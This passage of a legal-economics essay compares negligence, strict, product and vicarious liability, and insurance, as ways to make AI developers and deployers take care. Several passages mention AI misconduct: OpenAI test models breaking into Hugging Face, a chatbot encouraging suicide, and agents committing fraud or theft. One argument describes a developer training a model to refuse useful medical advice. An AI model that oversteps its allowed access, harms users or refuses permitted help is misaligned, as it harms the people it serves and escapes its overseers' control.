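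If the deployer is liable only for carelessness and the developer bears the remaining loss, a court has to judge only the deployer's care. It would get the same result by judging the developer's testing and making the deployer pay for the rest. The choice depends on whose precautions are easier to check. A court can easily check whether a deployer set a spending limit, while a dispute over whether a developer tested enough could last months. That favours leaving the remaining loss with the developer. But it is also hard to check whether a deployer read its alerts, and if the developer bears the remaining loss, the deployer has little reason to read them more attentively than a court can verify.

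Parisi later extended the rule to other third parties and considered their incentive to monitor injurers and victims. A developer that pays only when the deployer was careful has a good reason to keep logs that prove the deployer's carelessness. It also has reason to write instructions so demanding that hardly any deployer can follow them. A court would therefore have to decide which instructions were reasonable.

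The last row of the table shows how a contract can undo the rule. Gabison and Xian think contracts are the best way to divide these risks once the law has settled who is liable, because developers can't anticipate how customers will use their agents. Their argument is persuasive when a deployer can check the developer's testing, but when it can't, the law would do better to stop the developer from passing the residual loss back to it.

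A deployer with only 300 in assets causes a different problem. If the developer has tested the agent, carelessness costs the deployer an expected 15 (5% of 300), which is less than the 20 it would spend on permissions, so it stops taking care. The developer then has no reason to test, because it owes nothing when a careless deployer has an accident. The rule works only if the deployer has more than 400 at stake. Compulsory insurance could provide that stake if the premium depended on the deployer's permissions.

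### Negligence and its rivals

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main rule for developers. He points out that negligence covers everything a developer does, including storing a model, testing it internally and deciding who may use it. It therefore rewards both testing and monitoring, as far as a court can judge them.

Weil objects that negligence depends only on whether the developer left out some reasonable precaution. If current science can't predict or prevent a model's behaviour, he argues, no such precaution exists and the victim loses. Ramakrishnan answers that releasing a model despite a large remaining risk can itself be negligent. He cites a 2014 Pennsylvania decision that a drug company breaches its duty of care by selling a drug it knows is too harmful for anyone to use. A judge in a 1951 English case likewise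 said that a club shouldn't play cricket at all on a ground where it can't avoid creating a substantial risk to others.

Ramakrishnan is probably right that a court could reach such decisions. He found no case in which an AI developer had defended itself by calling its model's dangerous behaviour unpredictable. Developers say instead that they took reasonable precautions, as OpenAI did when the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself, blamed ChatGPT. But under negligence a jury must decide whether the benefits of releasing a model justified the risk. Strict liability leaves that judgment to the company, which knows more about the model than a jury does and pays if its judgment is wrong.

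Carelessness is also hard to prove, since most of the evidence and many of the experts are inside AI companies. Ramakrishnan would let a jury infer negligence from a clear malfunction, such as a chatbot that encourages suicide. In a stronger version, the developer would lose unless it proved it had been careful. This would bring negligence close to strict liability for the worst behaviour, but a careful developer could still win.

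Product liability mainly rewards good design before sale. Ramakrishnan thinks it fits AI models badly, because training produces a model's behaviour without anyone designing it directly. Product liability also does little to reward monitoring by a developer's staff, and it doesn't reach models that the developer has neither sold nor distributed, such as the OpenAI models that were still under test when they broke into Hugging Face.

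Product law also tends to focus on customers instead of strangers. In *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), people injured by a bomb made from fertiliser sued the fertiliser's manufacturer. The court dismissed the claim partly because the plaintiffs couldn't show that the fertiliser was less safe than a farmer would expect. A similar test could protect the developer of a model that serves its users well but helps one of them attack someone else.

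Vicarious liability would give a deployer a reason to choose a well-tested agent, restrict it and monitor it, even where no court could identify a missing precaution. However, the victim must show that the agent did something that would be a wrong if a person had done it, which is fairly easy for theft or fraud and much harder for carelessness. To judge carelessness, some scholars would compare an AI system's error rate with that of human professionals. Ramakrishnan replies that if nearly all doctors come to rely on the same diagnostic model, its errors will set the standard by which courts judge it.

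Extending vicarious liability to developers could also distort their choice of precautions. Suppose a developer can train its model to refuse suspicious requests for help with hacking, or can check users' identities before giving them access. If the developer is liable only when the model itself behaves badly, it has a reason to prefer the training even where identity checks would prevent more attacks.

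Vicarious liability has an advantage when an agent defrauds someone, because negligence law seldom covers purely financial loss. Ramakrishnan would fill this gap with a duty to take care not to release agents that commit acts that would be crimes or intentional torts if a person did them. The victim would still have to prove carelessness. If an agent stole a supplier's price list despite careful testing, the supplier would recover under vicarious liability but not under Ramakrishnan's rule.

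In *Untangling AI Liability*, Abraham and Sharkey (2026) doubt that any one rule suits all these cases. They would apply negligence, product liability, strict liability or special legislation, depending on the use of AI and the kind of harm.

### Harm larger than the company

Strict liability weakens when a developer can't pay for the harm it causes, as it does for any judgment-proof owner. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer that has $5 billion in assets, could cause $200 billion of harm, and can choose among three safety programmes. The totals below, in millions of dollars, apply strict liability to his figures.

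| Safety programme | Cost | Risk of disaster | Total if the developer can lose $5 billion | Total if it can pay in full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2% | 100 | 4,000 |
| Basic | 10 | 1% | **60** | 2,010 |
| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 75 | 1,050 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 205 | **400** |

The developer chooses the basic programme, although the comprehensive one would be far better for society as a whole. Ramakrishnan argues, as Shavell did, that negligence gives such a company more reason to be careful than strict liability does. He adds that under negligence a company's lawyers can argue for safety measures as protection against bankruptcy.

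His own figures support this only in part. If courts require the advanced programme, the developer would adopt it, since it would spend $50 million to avoid an expected loss of $60 million with the basic one. But if courts require the comprehensive programme, the developer would have to spend $200 million to avoid the same loss, so it would stay with the basic programme and risk bankruptcy.

Under strict liability, the developer would choose the comprehensive programme if it had more than $37.5 billion to lose. Under negligence, it would do so if courts required that programme and it had more than $30 billion to lose. Both amounts are less than a fifth of the harm, so how much the developer has to lose matters more here than which rule applies. According to Harvard College (2026), Weil's framework includes insurance requirements that increase with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities.

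A developer that expects lawsuits over a disaster to bankrupt it has little more to lose, so it may rush out a risky new model in the hope of earning enough to survive. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could make directors personally liable for a catastrophe if the company had not hired independent experts to look for such risks. Directors couldn't pay for much of the harm either, but the threat of liability might make them hire the experts.

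### Untraceable attacks and downloadable models

Even under strict liability, the victim must prove which model caused the harm. If a criminal uses a hosted model to attack a power company, the developer's logs may identify it, but if he runs a downloaded model on his own computer, there may be no evidence of which one he used. Ramakrishnan warns that strict liability could therefore encourage developers to release models for download. Under negligence, a developer that did so without a good reason would at least risk being found careless.

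Courts have sometimes made causation easier to prove. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), the court held that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may infer that the act caused it. In cases about the drug DES, some courts let victims recover from manufacturers according to their market shares, because nobody could tell whose pills a particular mother had taken. Dividing liability this way would suit AI less well, because the pills were practically identical, while one downloaded model may be much better at hacking than another.

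Mukherjee and Chang propose a graph of causes that would help courts divide blame among developers, deployers, users and firms that retrain models. It could be useful when several companies kept records, but it can't identify a model that left no records.

Some organisations would make developers strictly liable for malicious use of models they have openly released, and even of models stolen from them, according to a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The case for liability is fairly strong when a model is stolen, because the developer controls its own security. Strict liability for open models could end releases that benefit many people. Outside researchers need a model's weights for much of their safety research, and defenders can use an open model to find weaknesses before criminals do.

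The best reply is to limit strict liability to models with especially dangerous abilities, such as designing a new virus, so that developers could still release most models freely. Ramakrishnan objects that the boundary would be hard to draw, because the ability to find flaws in software helps people both repair it and attack it. He also notes that American courts have generally refused to hold sellers of dangerous things, such as guns, strictly liable for what buyers do with them. A legislature could impose that liability by statute and list the abilities it covers. The list would sometimes be arbitrary, as the rule on wild animals was when applied to a tame circus elephant, but a court could apply it without deciding whether each release was reasonable.

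### Innovation and small firms

Ramakrishnan's strongest argument against strict liability is that developers would pay for all the harm their models do but collect only part of the benefit. Suppose a model's advice on the safe dose of a medicine is worth 5 to the average user, earns the developer 1 and causes expected harm of 2 because a few users misuse it. The advice does more good than harm, but a strictly liable developer loses 1 on average each time the model answers, so it trains the model to refuse.

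Weil and Shavell would solve this with subsidies. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy wouldn't change how the model answers this question. The developer would take the money and still train the model to refuse, unless the state paid for each useful answer. No agency could set such payments for everything a model does.

This objection is convincing for medical advice, teaching and other information that helps many people. It is weaker for agents that act for a business. When a shop's purchasing agent finds cheaper lamps, the shop keeps most of the savings, so making the shop pay for harm the agent causes is much less likely to discourage worthwhile use.

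*The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) responds to Kevin Frazier's argument that different liability rules in each state would stifle innovation and put smaller developers at a disadvantage. A single federal rule would remove the differences between states, though small firms would still find strict liability hard to bear. But a small firm's model can do as much damage as a large one's, and if the firm can't pay for that damage or find an insurer, strangers are in effect subsidising it. Basing insurance requirements on dangerous capabilities rather than company size would more accurately spare small developers whose models are harmless.

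### Insurers as overseers

An insurer has its own money at risk, so it has a reason to check a deployer's precautions before an accident, which victims can't do. Before selling a policy, it can audit an agent's permissions and test how quickly staff can shut the agent down. It can refuse to pay a claim if the deployer removed a spending limit after buying the policy, and it can charge more or decline to renew after an accident.

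How much this improves oversight depends on how well the insurer can observe it. Suppose an agent can cause 1,000 in harm, and oversight costs as much and reduces risk as much as in the courier example. An uninsured deployer that can pay in full chooses full oversight, at a total cost of 55. If it buys complete cover at a flat price, oversight no longer saves it anything, so it does none, and the agent becomes ten times as likely to cause harm. Once all its customers behave this way, the insurer has to charge each of them at least 100 to cover its claims.

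Now suppose the insurer can check whether the agent has spending limits, but not whether anyone reads its alerts. It charges 100 without limits and 40 with them. The deployer's total cost is 100 with no oversight, 60 with basic oversight (the limits alone) and 85 with full oversight, so it sets the limits and ignores the alerts. A *deductible*, the part of each loss that the deployer pays itself, would help only if it exceeded about 833. An insurer could do more with activity logs, using them to check how quickly staff respond to alerts and adjust the price.

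An insurer with thousands of customers may also notice that the same model repeats a mistake. But a shared model exposes the insurer to many claims at once. Suppose 10,000 shops each have a 1% chance a year of causing a loss of 40,000. If the losses are independent, the insurer pays about 4 million a year and almost never more than 6 million. If one faulty update can affect every shop, the insurer may pay nothing for decades and then 400 million in a day. The average yearly payout is the same in both cases, but the insurer needs far more capital in the second.

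Some insurers have tried to avoid covering AI risks. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy terms for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general business liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley had drafted a broader exclusion for any use of AI, for policies such as those that protect company directors. An exclusion puts the loss back on the deployer, which gives a deployer with enough money to pay more reason to supervise. If the deployer can't pay, the victim may go uncompensated.

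Other companies saw a new market in insuring AI. In April 2025 the Canadian firm Armilla began offering cover from insurers at Lloyd's of London for losses caused by AI tools that perform worse than expected. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which launched publicly that July, combines insurance for AI agents with a safety standard and audits. These policies come closer to making the insurer an overseer, because the insurer examines the system before accepting the risk. So far, however, they mainly suit ordinary business losses, not the catastrophes that worry Weil.

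Nobody has to buy such a policy, and deployers with few assets to lose have little reason to. In October 2020 the European Parliament proposed strict liability and compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk AI systems, including both the deployer and any developer that continued to control the system. The proposal limited compensation for a single accident to €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage, however many people were harmed. Such low limits would have made insurance easier to sell, but they would also have given operators less reason to supervise the systems that could do the most damage. The European Commission instead proposed the fault-based AI Liability Directive, which it has since withdrawn.

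A compulsory scheme also has to let insurers refuse careless applicants, as sureties could in Texas. If the law guaranteed every deployer a policy at a standard price, it would remove the reason to supervise.

The largest developers would have difficulty covering the amount required. The developer in Ramakrishnan's example would need more than $37.5 billion at stake, more than twice the American nuclear fund. Developers could pool the risk as nuclear operators do, but each should first pay a large share of the cost of its own accidents. Some American states, including California and New York, don't allow companies to insure against punitive damages, so in those states the punitive damages Weil proposes would deter a developer only up to the value of its own assets.
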